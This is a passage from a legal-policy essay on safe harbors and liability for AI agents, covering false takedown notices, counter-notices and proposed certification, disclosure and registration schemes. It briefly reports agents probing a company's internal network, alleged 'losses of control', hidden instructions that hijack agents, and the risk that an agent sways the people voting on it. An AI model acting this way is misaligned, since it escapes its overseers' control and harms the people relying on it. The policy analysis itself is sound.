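Fiala and Husovec offer some support for the idea that a company resists removal when removal damages its product. Google often fights requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to hide certain results about them, but it has a worse record of protecting lawful material from copyright claims. They suggest that Google cares more about the first kind of request because gaps in its results make its search engine less useful. Perplexity's refusal to keep its shopping agent off Amazon fits the same explanation, since the agent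 would be much less useful to shoppers without access to Amazon. These two examples are weak evidence, however, because they were chosen for fitting the explanation.

A customer who pays $5 a month to run an agent is worth as little to a cloud service as one video is to YouTube, so a complaint that the agent is attacking other computers may be enough for the service to suspend the agent, perhaps in the middle of a job. The service would be much more patient with a customer who pays $1 million a month, so small deployers would suffer most from false complaints. The *Cox* decision weakens this prediction for copyright complaints, because a cloud service that merely provides computing power now has little reason to fear liability for a customer's infringement.

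The prediction is also less certain for websites. If the chair-rental shop makes $20 on an order and a flood of orders costs it $5,000, it should admit agents as long as fewer than one visit in 250 goes wrong. In the example, only one visit in 10,000 does, so the expected loss per visit is 50 cents. An owner who knew this would let the agents in, but one who has just lost a weekend's trade doesn't know the true rate and may block every agent she can identify.

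Researchers could test these predictions by adapting Nas's method to use true complaints as well as false ones. They could set up dummy shops with slow pages, wait for agents to place duplicate orders, and report the fault to the deployers. They could also send deployers and cloud services reports of incidents that never happened. If the predictions are right, deployers will leave many real faults unrepaired, and cloud services will suspend many agents over false reports.

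Deployers' records would provide a larger sample. For each complaint, researchers would need to know when it arrived, what the deployer did and when, how much the agent was earning, and whether an independent reviewer considered the complaint sound. If deployers withdraw or repair their most profitable agents as quickly as their least profitable ones after similar complaints, the prediction about deployers is wrong. In studies of websites, researchers could use signed requests to follow an agent that one shop has blocked and see how it behaves at shops that let it in.

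## False notices and the right to contest them

The researchers who complained about Mill and Multatuli sent false notices to test how hosts would react. Other people send them to bury a news story or hurt a competitor, and hosts that remove material without checking make this easy. American and European law both let the person affected object and provide for consequences for abuse. A safe harbor for agents would need similar protections, since a business that depends on an agent can lose a lot of money in the days it takes to disprove a complaint.

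### Who sends false notices

On March 25, 2026, the British trade magazine Press Gazette published an investigation of Clickout Media, a company that buys news websites and uses their reputations to promote online casinos. Within days, Google removed the article from its search results. *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that an anonymous complaint had accused the magazine of copying an article in The Verge, which had not complained. Google restored the investigation on March 31, but Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* points out that readers probably missed it when interest was highest. *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (Waugh, 2026) reports that another false notice led to the removal of a second Press Gazette story about the company in June. Nobody has shown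 who was behind either notice.

Some people file false notices for money. In the summer of 2026, YouTube removed the channel of Monitori, a news outlet in Georgia. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) recounts that a Monitori reporter then posed as a customer and wrote to a complainant, who told her his agency charged $3,000 to $5,000 to get a channel closed. When she revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw his complaints for $380 a video. YouTube later restored the channel. Waugh found freelancers offering simpler takedowns for as little as €20.

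Competitors use false notices too. In November 2023 Google sued two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, who were apparently connected with websites selling T-shirts (Google, 2023). It accused them of using at least 65 accounts to complain about more than 117,000 web addresses, many of them belonging to rival T-shirt shops. They had sworn under penalty of perjury that they acted for the copyright owners, who supposedly included Amazon and Elon Musk. Google's *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* puts the damage at over 100,000 businesses' websites and millions of dollars. That may overstate the number of businesses, because the lawsuit counted web addresses and one shop can have thousands.

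In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), a federal court in California banned the defendants, who never responded to the lawsuit, from sending false notices and from opening Google accounts. Google had also sued for damages, but it asked for no money when it requested a default judgment, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. An American court order may do little to stop people abroad who use false names.

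Impersonation can also be an end in itself. A YouTuber named Minor sent YouTube notices in the name of the games company Bungie, targeting videos that Bungie's policy allowed. A court found him liable after he admitted he had no authority to send them and had "gravely messed up", according to TorrentFreak's *YouTuber Liable For Bogus DMCA Notice “Awareness Campaign” Targeting Bungie*.

Some false notices come from carelessness. In the second half of 2025, Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, received 838 reports it could not act on from a single monitoring company, Enforcity. Automattic says in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that Enforcity sent AI-generated notices about material Automattic did not host, and kept sending them after repeated corrections. Automattic suspects that such companies earn money for each report, valid or not.

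In 2025, YouTube's reviewers rejected more than 6% of the removal requests sent through its public form as probably false claims of ownership, according to TorrentFreak. That figure includes only the false claims YouTube caught. The rate was more than ten times that of YouTube's other removal tools, most of which it offers only to selected copyright owners. Restricting access therefore seems to reduce abuse, but it also shuts out most small copyright owners.

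### Why the American penalty is weak

Section 512(f) makes anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes liable for the resulting damages, including lawyers' fees. The same rule applies to a user who lies in a counter-notice. Because the misrepresentation must be knowing, an honest mistake does not create liability under this section.

Michael Rossi ran a website that advertised full-length films for download, though he said he had none to offer. The film studios' trade association complained to his host without trying to download one. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit held that a sender acts in good faith if it sincerely believes its complaint, even if a careful person would have checked first.

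Universal Music had YouTube remove Stephanie Lenz's 29-second video of her young son dancing to a Prince song. In her case, the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. But the court kept the *Rossi* test, so an owner that considers fair use and sincerely reaches the wrong answer is still not liable.

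A case from Waltham, Massachusetts, shows how little thought a sender must give to fair use before sending a takedown notice. Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists, posted clips of city meetings that the local public-access television station had filmed. In September 2023 the station sent notices about fifteen clips, and YouTube disabled the whole channel days before a local election. The station's employee had read an email about fair use, watched a YouTube video about it, and left out clips that he thought might qualify. In August 2026 a federal court ruled that this was enough, and that it did not matter whether the station also wanted to silence the channel, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*.

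EFF, which represents the journalists, plans to appeal. It argues in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026) that a sender's belief should also have to be reasonable. That would protect more lawful speech, but a photographer without a lawyer could owe damages for misjudging fair use, which even judges disagree about. The case for a stricter test is stronger for companies that send notices in bulk, because they can afford to check them. At present, automation may even help these companies avoid liability. Plagiarism Today's *What Happens When AI Files Bad DMCA Takedowns* warns that a person who lets AI send notices can say he never meant to send a false one.

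In a 2025 dispute between sellers of washing machines, a court held that section 512(f) covers false claims of infringement but not false claims of ownership. Minor was liable partly because he had also misrepresented that the videos infringed. A false claim of ownership may still be perjury, but according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* (2025), no one has ever been prosecuted for perjury over a takedown notice.

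Even a victim who wins may recover little. In a case brought by WordPress.com's owner and a blogger, the court awarded legal costs and the value of staff time but nothing for harm to reputation or for speech that the notice had discouraged, according to the law firm Finnegan. In September 2026 a Texas court held that section 512(f) doesn't allow orders to stop false notices. Google got such an order, but it had also sued for breach of its terms of service. The same month, an Oregon court let an artist continue her section 512(f) claim over notices that had led to the suspension of her online stores. It dismissed her claim for interference with her business because section 512(f) displaces that part of state law.

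### The counter-notice

A user who sends a counter-notice must wait ten to fourteen business days for the host to restore the material, even if the complaint was absurd. Eric Goldman's blog post *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* (2026) notes that the law does not require the host to honor the counter-notice at all. A host that ignores one loses its statutory protection against a lawsuit by the user, but its terms of service often rule out such a lawsuit.

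These rules cover stored material but not search results. Press Gazette heard nothing from Google about either removal. A counter-notice also gives the complainant the user's name and address, which is dangerous for a journalist if the complainant works for a hostile government.

How often users object depends heavily on the service. In 2025, uploaders contested 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's public form (about 267,000), but only 0.51% of Content ID claims. Cloudflare, which also offers hosting, acted on 54,357 copyright reports in the first half of 2025 and received four counter-notices or appeals, about one for every 13,600 reports, according to its *Transparency Report*.

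Many objections never reach the complainant. In the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded only about 21% of counter-notices and rejected most of the others because they were incomplete or did not explain the user's right to the material. One typical inadequate explanation was that the uploader had credited the copyright owner, which is not the same as having permission. Fewer than 1% of counter-notices led to a lawsuit.

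Users who don't contest a complaint may have no good defense, as when someone has uploaded an entire film, but they may also not understand the procedure or be afraid of a lawsuit. Uploaders won 67% of the Content ID disputes they started in 2025, but this doesn't mean that two-thirds of all claims were wrong. People with good arguments are more likely to object, and some win because the claimant doesn't answer in time.

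The effort is also unequal, because a fraudulent company can file complaints automatically while its victims usually have to answer them one by one (Tax Policy Associates, *The invisible campaign to censor the internet*, 2024). But making counter-notices faster would help dishonest users too. In Eric Goldman's blog post *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive* (2026), a video maker named Cordova accuses other YouTubers of using false counter-notices to get their copies restored, allegedly knowing he might not be able to afford a lawsuit. He says one of them demanded $9,000.

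The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which sets a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images, has no counter-notice process and no equivalent of section 512(f). It also protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith. Automatic restoration would be cruel to victims, because an abuser could get an image put back by denying the complaint. But Congress could have provided a private review for people who say a request was false, and kept the image down in the meantime.

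### Redress in Europe

The Digital Services Act requires a host that removes content to tell the user whether it acted on a notice and how to object. The host has to name the notifier only where strictly necessary. A platform may not let software alone decide an internal complaint, and the user can still go to an outside dispute body. After a warning, all but small platforms must also suspend the handling of notices from anyone who frequently sends obviously unfounded ones. This rule would help Automattic with a sender like Enforcity, but someone with 65 accounts can keep switching names.

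Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users have challenged internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate varies widely between platforms. A table in Kieran Maynard's blog post *DSA appeals do they work* gives 93.5% for the shopping site SHEIN and 9.6% for YouTube. A high rate could come from careless removals or from a generous appeals process, so we can't use it to judge which platform treats users better. The figures are also a poor guide to false notices about illegal material, because 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms.

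Users often win before the outside bodies when the platform supplies the disputed material. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. The Dublin-based body disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases in which it could review the material, and in 52% of those about removed posts. But in 72% of all cases the platform did not supply the material, and the body decided for the user by default. It received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150. It does not handle copyright disputes.

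Another body, User Rights in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. Its decisions aren't binding either. Eder and Russo, who work for User Rights, report with colleagues in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that TikTok ended up following them in close to 90% of cases and Meta in about 13%. Europe therefore offers more ways to object than the United States, but not necessarily a quick result. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, which would be far too long for a business waiting to get its agent back.

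### A false complaint before Mother's Day

Suppose a florist with three employees uses an agent to order flowers. Every night it compares prices at thirty wholesalers and places about ten orders. Ten days before Mother's Day, a rival across town tells the deployer that the florist's agent has flooded his website with forty fake orders. He uses AI to write the complaint and invent matching server records, which takes a few minutes and costs $20.

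Suppose Congress has copied section 512 for agents but shortened the wait for reinstatement after an objection to ten days. A deployer receives a complaint about a florist's agent and suspends the agent to keep its immunity, without having to decide whether the complaint is true. The florist objects the same day.

The florist now has to order by telephone. She loses $400 a day in profit because she runs short of popular flowers, and she pays $100 a day in overtime, for a total loss of $5,000 over ten days. The deployer, which earns $1 an errand, loses $100 and has little reason to investigate. The rival gains $2,000, half of her lost profit. The wholesalers lose less, because he buys some of the flowers she would have bought.

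A rival who considers only money will send the complaint if

g × d > c + (q × F)

where g is his gain for each day of the suspension, d is the number of days, c is the cost of complaining, q is the chance that he has to pay a penalty, and F is its size. With no penalty, he gains $2,000 for $20.

Congress could change the complainant's incentive by requiring a sworn statement. If he lied, he would have a 2% chance of paying a $10,000 penalty. Congress could also require a $200 deposit, which he would forfeit if a reviewer later found that he invented the complaint. It could require the deployer to review the complaint within a day, or to block the agent only from the complainant's website. The table assumes that a reviewer recognizes nine in ten false complaints, and that the suspension runs for the full ten days if the reviewer misses one.

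| Safeguard | Rival's expected profit | Florist's expected loss if he complains | Burden on a genuine victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,980 | $5,000 | None |
| Sworn statement | $1,780 | $5,000 | A few minutes, and giving her name |
| $200 deposit | $1,800 | $5,000 | $200 until the review ends, or for good if it goes wrong |
| Review within a day | $360 | $950 | Sending evidence quickly |
| Block from one website | −$20 | $0 | None, if the harm is confined to her site |

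A sworn statement is the easiest safeguard for an honest victim to meet, but it would deter the rival only if his chance of paying the penalty reached almost 20%. The men Google sued had also sworn to their notices. Deployers would therefore have to verify who is complaining. Some victims have good reason to hide their names from the agent's user, such as a woman whose former partner uses an agent to harass her. The deployer could keep her name confidential unless a court found reason to believe that she had lied.

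Without other safeguards, a deposit would have to be about $2,200 to deter the rival. The owner of the chair-rental shop, who had just lost a weekend's trade, might not have that much to spare, and someone who had lost $50 wouldn't risk even $200. Small deposits work better against bulk senders, because a thousand complaints would tie up $200,000. A small deposit would not stop a client willing to pay $5,000 to close a news channel. The sender should lose the deposit only for dishonesty, since a victim often can't tell whose agent caused the harm.

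The one-day review helps the florist much more, and it doesn't have to delay help for a genuine victim if the deployer pauses the agent first. A deployer can also check some complaints more easily than a host can. YouTube can't tell from a video whether the uploader had a licence, but the agent's log should show whether it ever visited the rival's website. At the staff costs assumed earlier, a 15-minute check would cost $12.50. A cleverer rival could build a slow page that tricks the agent into placing real repeat orders, then complain about them truthfully. The log would support his complaint, so the reviewer would also have to ask why the agent was on a competing florist's website.

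Blocking the agent only from the complainant's website removes the rival's motive for a false notice, because the florist never buys from him. It would also have immediately protected the chair-rental shop from further orders. But if the agent did have a fault, other shops would still be exposed, so the deployer would have to investigate anyway. Blocking one website is too narrow a response when someone reports that an agent is breaking into computers or leaking medical records. The deployer should then stop the agent completely and finish its review within hours, even though some of these reports will be false.

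For ordinary complaints about orders, the best combination is probably to block the agent from the complainant's website immediately, review the complaint within a day, and require a sworn statement from a person whose identity the deployer has verified. Deposits could then be required only from bulk senders and people who have lied before. Congress should also let victims of false complaints keep their state-law claims. Otherwise the florist could lose her claim for interference with her business, as the artist in Oregon did.

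False complaints could do much more damage if enough of them forced a deployer to withdraw an agent from all its customers. The deployer in the earlier examples earns $40,000 a week. A competing deployer could send fifty false complaints with a $200 deposit on each, expect to forfeit $9,000, and come out ahead if it won more than a quarter of that business for a week. Only complaints that pass review should therefore count towards withdrawing an agent, however many arrive.

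## Proposals to protect AI companies in exchange for compliance

A host keeps its section 512 protection mainly by responding to complaints. Several scholars and legislators would instead protect AI companies that take precautions before anyone complains. Rivals can't abuse such a rule by sending false notices. But a company could pass an inspection and still have an agent that later floods a shop with orders.

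### An "AI harbour" for copyright

The proposal closest to section 512 covers only copyright. Lin and Guan (2025), in *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, argue that AI systems that generate text, images and music break three assumptions behind the statute. First, several companies share responsibility for each output, including those that supplied the data, trained the model and offered it to the public. Second, these companies help make the output, whereas a host only stores files. Third, a host can remove a file because it stays in one place, but an AI system produces something new for each user and delivers it privately, so the copyright owner may never see it.

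Under the proposal, a company would be immune from copyright claims over outputs if it carried out the duties of its role:

- Data suppliers would disclose where their data came from.
- Model developers would choose training data carefully, watermark outputs (add a signal that marks them as AI-made), and reduce memorization, a model's tendency to reproduce parts of its training data.
- Deployers would filter outputs, handle complaints and have a repeat-infringer policy.

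Lin and Guan propose an AI Division in the Copyright Office that would certify companies, audit them and endorse technical standards that the industry helps to develop. A company that failed an audit would presumably lose its protection.

Suppose an image generator gives a café owner a poster that closely copies a photographer's picture of a lighthouse. Deleting the poster after the photographer complains won't stop the system from making the same picture for a hotel the next day. The deployer would therefore also have to adjust its filter, and the developer should already have made such copying less likely. A complaint triggers only the deployer's duties, since the other duties apply before any harm occurs.

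Lin and Guan consider two serious objections, that the scheme would be hard to administer and that it fits awkwardly with fair use. The standard technical measures that Congress expected under section 512 never emerged, and the AI Division would do better only if it could adopt a standard that one side opposed. A filter also can't reliably determine whether the café's poster is a copy or a parody, so a deployer that wanted to keep its immunity would probably block both.

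The protection is also less useful than it was when the article appeared in August 2025, because *Cox v. Sony* has since reduced the risk of liability for users' infringement. A company would still want the immunity if a court might treat it as making the copy itself. The immunity would not help the deployer of the chair-renting agent, because the thirty orders didn't involve copying anything.

### Certification by private bodies

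Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would protect developers from a much wider range of lawsuits. The exchange has four stages:

1. The government licenses several private bodies to oversee the developers of the most capable AI models.
2. A developer that wants protection chooses one of these bodies. No developer has to take part.
3. The body certifies the developer if it meets a heightened standard of care.
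4. While the certificate lasts, people harmed by a customer's misuse of the developer's models can't sue the developer under tort law.

The private body could withdraw a certificate from a developer that broke its rules, and the government could withdraw the license of a body that overlooked violations. Reckless developers would get no protection.

Ball doubts that a central regulator could keep up with AI. Because developers update their models almost every week, he would have the certifying bodies approve whole companies rather than individual models. The bodies would compete on cost, standards and methods of inspection. Their standards might require a developer to watch for illicit requests and to make its models resist hidden instructions that could hijack an agent. These requirements would apply before any harm occurs, and no part of the exchange would depend on a victim's complaint.

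The plan protects certified developers only against claims over misuse by users, which is an important limit for agents. If a man tells an agent to empty a pensioner's bank account, she could sue him but not the developer. She could still sue the developer if the agent emptied her account by mistake while paying the man's bills. The thirty chair orders were a mistake of this kind. OpenAI would have had no protection for the Hugging Face breach either, since no customer was involved. The plan therefore preserves liability for faults in the developer's own model, which the developer is best placed to repair. It also leaves civil-rights and consumer-protection law unchanged, so a certificate would not have blocked a discrimination claim like Derek Mobley's against Workday.

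The protection would appeal most to large developers. A certificate would be worth up to $10 million to a developer facing a 1% chance of a $1 billion judgment over a customer's crime. The plan protects only frontier developers, so a small deployer that builds agents on someone else's model would gain nothing.

The main danger is that developers will choose the most lenient body. Ball anticipates this "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it, but credit-rating agencies show how hard it is to prevent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them and could take their business to whichever agency was most generous. The threat of losing its government license might do little to deter a large body. If it had certified half the industry, officials might hesitate to leave all those developers unprotected at once.

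California considered such a proposal in 2025. Under SB 813, a bill from State Senator Jerry McNerney, the attorney general would have chosen private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI developers. Certification would have given developers protection in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. The attorney general could have dropped an organization that lost its independence from the industry or failed to follow its own plan. The bill did not pass that year.

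Under SB 813, a victim would have had to overcome a certificate that a private organization had issued before her injury, perhaps without testing for the fault that caused it. A similar bill could reduce this problem by requiring developers to send serious complaints to their certifier, which could then suspend the certificate until the developer fixed the fault.

### Immunity for disclosure

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers without requiring any inspection. It covers AI products that doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use in their work for clients. If an AI error harmed a client, the client couldn't sue the developer, but the professional would remain liable for malpractice.

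In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes what the model is for and how well it performs, and the model's specification, which sets out how it should behave. It would also have to tell professionals about the model's known weaknesses, and update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new kind of failure. A developer that missed this deadline could lose its immunity for any resulting harm, and the immunity would not cover recklessness or fraud. Nobody would check the documents in advance, so a court would decide whether they were good enough only after a client had sued.

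American law already treats prescription drugs similarly. A drug maker can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctors, because doctors know their patients and decide what to prescribe. Likewise, a doctor who asks an AI model for a dose and gets a dangerous answer can check it before a patient takes anything.

The comparison is much weaker for agents. A lawyer who lets an agent file routine documents overnight has no chance to check each one, and he can't tell from the model's published error rate which document is wrong. The Future of Life Institute's complaint about contracts that shift responsibility onto smaller businesses applies here too, though in this case Congress would shift it. A small medical practice, for example, would bear the whole loss from a fault that only the developer could fix.

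The bill's conditions mostly apply before any harm occurs. A complaint matters only if it reveals a new kind of failure, and even then the developer has to update a document but doesn't have to fix the model. The bill would not protect anyone in the chair-rental case, because renting chairs for a party isn't a professional service.

### A bond and a vote

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes letting the people an agent affects decide whether it keeps running. The deployer would post a bond, money it could lose if the agent did harm. Its liability would be capped at the bond as long as the agent stayed within limits those people had approved.

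Approval comes from a vote that the deployer must win again in each period. Verified people spend units of a special currency to support the agent or to oppose it. To stop one rich person from deciding the result, the system adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total:

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

In the paper's example, five supporters spend 4 units each and one objector spends 36. Under simple addition, the objector would win 36 to 20. Under the formula, the supporters get (5 × 2)² = 100 and the objector gets 6² = 36, so the agent runs.

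An agent would need a larger voting margin to start than to continue, which would keep it from switching on and off when opinion is evenly divided. The margin would also determine how much computing power the agent receives, up to a safety ceiling that no vote could raise. The deployer's chips would check a signed license stating the agent's computing budget and its expiry date, so an agent that lost the vote would run out of computing power without anyone ordering it to stop. Hardware records would show which model ran and how much computing power it used. A separate process would decide whether the agent had caused harm, and people could challenge the findings.

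This is the only proposal that sets money aside for harm, but the cap can leave victims with very little. Suppose the deployer of the chair-renting agent posts a $50,000 bond and the agent floods four shops a week, costing each $5,000. The losses would exceed the bond in the third week. Unless the deployer had to top up the bond, its only financial reason to prevent later floods would be the risk of losing the next vote.

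The shops would probably lose that vote. If all 40,000 customers spent one unit each, their support would come to 1.6 billion. The 208 shops that the agent floods in a year could match this only if each spent about 37,000 units. If only 400 customers voted, fewer than four units from each shop would be enough. The formula protects many people with small stakes from a few rich ones, but here the smaller group is the shops, which suffer the serious losses.

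Chandra and colleagues propose the system only for agents that affect a definable community and whose harm is reversible and grows with the computing power they use. A town's planning assistant might qualify, but the chair-renting agent would not, because it can visit any shop on the internet and needs very little computing power to place thirty orders. They also exclude catastrophic harm, and accept that a commercial company may have no reason to adopt the system unless a regulator requires it.

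They think the biggest unsolved problem is that an agent might influence the people who vote on it. A shopping agent that talks to its customers every day would have many chances to do so. The opponents' vote lets victims respond to harm, but only as a group, so a single victim with a sound complaint could still lose.

### Access without immunity

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act has several features of a safe harbor, including registration, revocation and a right to object. But it regulates agents' access to large websites and grants no immunity from lawsuits. Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by January 3, 2027.

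According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would require large platforms to let a user's chosen agent act for her "on the same terms as a user". In return, companies that offer these agents would have to register with the FTC and certify that they meet duties of loyalty, care, privacy and security. The FTC could remove companies that breach these duties from the register. The law would presume that an agent certified by an independent body met its duties unless someone proved otherwise.

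The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), which Warner released as a draft in June, defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. Under the draft, an agent must not benefit itself at its user's expense, and it may not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. It must also keep real-time records of what it does. The FTC could let companies register by declaring that they comply, and would have 180 days to evaluate each registration. A company could therefore apparently start using an agent months before anyone had checked it.

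No single agent company or platform may own or control a certifying body or provide most of its revenue. A body that received half its revenue from each of two agent companies would still qualify.

The draft lets a platform revoke an agent's access if its provider hasn't registered, if the user has withdrawn consent, or if the agent "repeatedly facilitates fraudulent or malicious activity". It has a longer procedure for an agent that fails a platform's privacy or security standards:

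1. The platform files its standards with the FTC, which publishes them.
2. If it blocks an agent for failing them, it reports the reasons to the FTC and tells the agent's provider.
3. The provider has 14 days to meet the standards. The draft put this figure in brackets, which marks it as provisional. The platform can keep the agent out until the provider shows that it complies.
4. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which can restore access if the platform acted arbitrarily or its evidence did not support the decision.

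The draft has no equivalent of section 512's automatic restoration. An agent stays blocked until its provider fixes the problem or wins the appeal, and the FTC has no deadline for deciding appeals. This protects platforms from dangerous agents but also lets them delay competitors. The draft also doesn't offer the cure period or the appeal to an agent that a platform has excluded for repeated malicious activity, so a platform could try to use that ground to keep out a competitor's agent.

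The bill might not have settled Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, whose agent works inside a browser. The bill would give registered agents a separate way into a platform, but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser and act as if they were the user.

The chair-rental shop would get almost nothing from the bill. The complaint procedure is for users, large platforms and agents, and the shop has far fewer than the 50 million customers a large platform must have. The bill's duties are owed mainly to the user. The shop owner would have no right to see the agent's records, and the user could have told the agent to delete them. When setting fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation, so thirty orders for one user would probably count as one violation at most.

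Large platforms would fare better because they could limit how often an agent makes requests, or charge for heavy use. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. Such a limit could have stopped the thirty orders, but the shop's owner would have had to know how to set one.

The draft would set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing agents from harming businesses through "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill as introduced still doesn't specify how consumers, sellers, platforms and agent companies should divide the losses when an agent acts without authority.

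In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) doubts that anyone could yet enforce the duties. Regulators would need reliable records of what an agent did and why, which she argues current technology can't provide. An agent may also misjudge what its user wants, and such a mistake can be hard to distinguish from disloyalty. Goodman thinks Congress could push companies to develop better auditing methods. She also worries about the FTC's independence, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies. A president could then pressure the FTC over which companies it registers.

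The bill's registration, security and loyalty rules apply before any harm occurs, while blocking and deregistration mostly respond to misconduct. The draft would hold a provider responsible for a "pattern or practice" of violations by any of its agents, which avoids the main weakness of a repeat-infringer policy aimed at users.

### Leniency for companies that report incidents

The White House has reportedly considered a different exchange, in which regulators would be more lenient toward AI companies that report their own incidents. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that President Trump created an AI task force in September 2026 and that it adopted its charter the next month. At a meeting on November 12, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months, according to *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (金融界, 2026),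 an article on a Chinese financial news site. They argued that the agencies' thresholds for acting on cybersecurity incidents might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information.

This account comes from one official, who asked for anonymity because the meeting was private. It is weak evidence of a settled policy and leaves unclear which incidents would qualify, how soon a company would have to report one, and what would make a company lose its leniency. The proposal would also reverse the administration's earlier position. In October the same task force warned developers that they would face unspecified consequences if they did not report and deal with incidents.

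Aviation has a more developed version of this exchange. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule can report it to a system run by NASA. If the pilot reports within ten days and meets certain other conditions, the Federal Aviation Administration doesn't impose a penalty. The leniency does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. Warner's separate Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary reporting system for AI incidents, modeled on aviation's, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

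Leniency for companies that report faults in their AI agents could be useful because the deployer often learns of a fault first. A company that expects a penalty for each report has a reason not to disclose what it finds. If OpenAI had reported the agents that probed its internal network in June, outside experts might have asked why it was restarting the tests.

But federal agencies can promise leniency only for their own penalties. They can't stop Hugging Face, a state attorney general or an injured customer from suing. A report could help those plaintiffs, because it would show that the company knew about the fault. A 2015 law gave companies some protection from liability when they shared information about security weaknesses. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, warned in September that this protection would expire at the end of the month unless Congress acted.

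Victims would also need to learn about the reports. The administration's framework for advanced AI had no process for companies to publicly report incidents their models caused before release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). If a company can avoid a penalty by reporting privately to the government, the people its agent harmed may never find out whom to sue.

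Companies might also report the same fault repeatedly instead of repairing it. If every report earned leniency, OpenAI could have received it for all of the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges. Leniency should therefore cover only the first report of a fault, and only if the company reports it before an outsider exposes it. OpenAI could then have earned leniency for the June incident by reporting it, but not for the attack, which Hugging Face disclosed first.

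### How the conditions compare

Certification, disclosure and registration can protect people who would never work out which company's agent had harmed them. But these measures depend on someone predicting the fault. An inspector who never tested the chair-renting agent on a slow order page would have approved it. Complaints can reveal faults that no one predicted, but only after someone has suffered a loss. The AI harbour, which is proposed only for copyright, combines both approaches. Developers would take precautions, and deployers would answer complaints.

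| Proposal | Who is protected, and from what | Condition | Who checks | How protection ends | When the condition applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI harbour | Data suppliers, developers and deployers, from copyright claims over outputs | Duties for each role | AI Division of the Copyright Office | Probably by failing an audit | Before harm; deployers also answer complaints |
| Ball's plan | Frontier developers, from tort claims over users' misuse | Heightened standard of care | Licensed private bodies | Loss of certificate, or recklessness | Before harm |
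| SB 813 (2025) | Certified developers, in suits over injury and property damage | Certification | Private bodies chosen by the attorney general | Loss of certificate | Before harm |
| RISE Act | Developers, from clients' claims over AI errors in professional work | Published documents about the model | A court, once a client sues | Late updates, recklessness or fraud | Before harm, with updates after new failures |
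| Resourced Authority | Deployers, from liability above the bond | Staying within approved limits | Hardware records and a process for judging harm | Leaving those limits | Before harm; opponents can later vote to stop the agent |
| AI AGENT Act | Nobody is immune; registered agents gain access to large platforms | Loyalty, care, security and records | FTC and independent certifiers | Deregistration, or blocking by a platform | Before harm, and after misconduct |
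| Task force's leniency | Companies that report incidents, from federal regulators' penalties | Reporting the incident | Each agency | Unclear | After an incident, without a complaint |

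## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

If the law shields a deployer from liability, the loss falls on the developer, the user or the victim, so a legislature designing a safe harbor has to decide which of them should bear it.

### Who could have prevented the harm, and who can pay

Several companies may build and run one agent, and each can blame the others. Kolt warns that if liability depends mainly on blame, they may all point to the agent's autonomy. Basing liability on control isn't much better, because a company could then reduce its liability by supervising its agent less.

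Kolt suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. A court would look at what each party knew (the results of safety tests, for example), whether it could change the agent's design or operation, and how much money and technical skill it had.

Economists call the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost the least-cost avoider. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that this is often the developer, which controls the model's design, training data and safety protocols. But it can depend on how many deployers use the model. Suppose an agent places repeat orders when a page loads slowly. Each deployer could build a limit on repeat orders for $3,000, or the developer could retrain the model to handle slow pages for $100,000. With 20 deployers, the limits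 cost $60,000 in total and are cheaper. With more than 33, retraining is cheaper.

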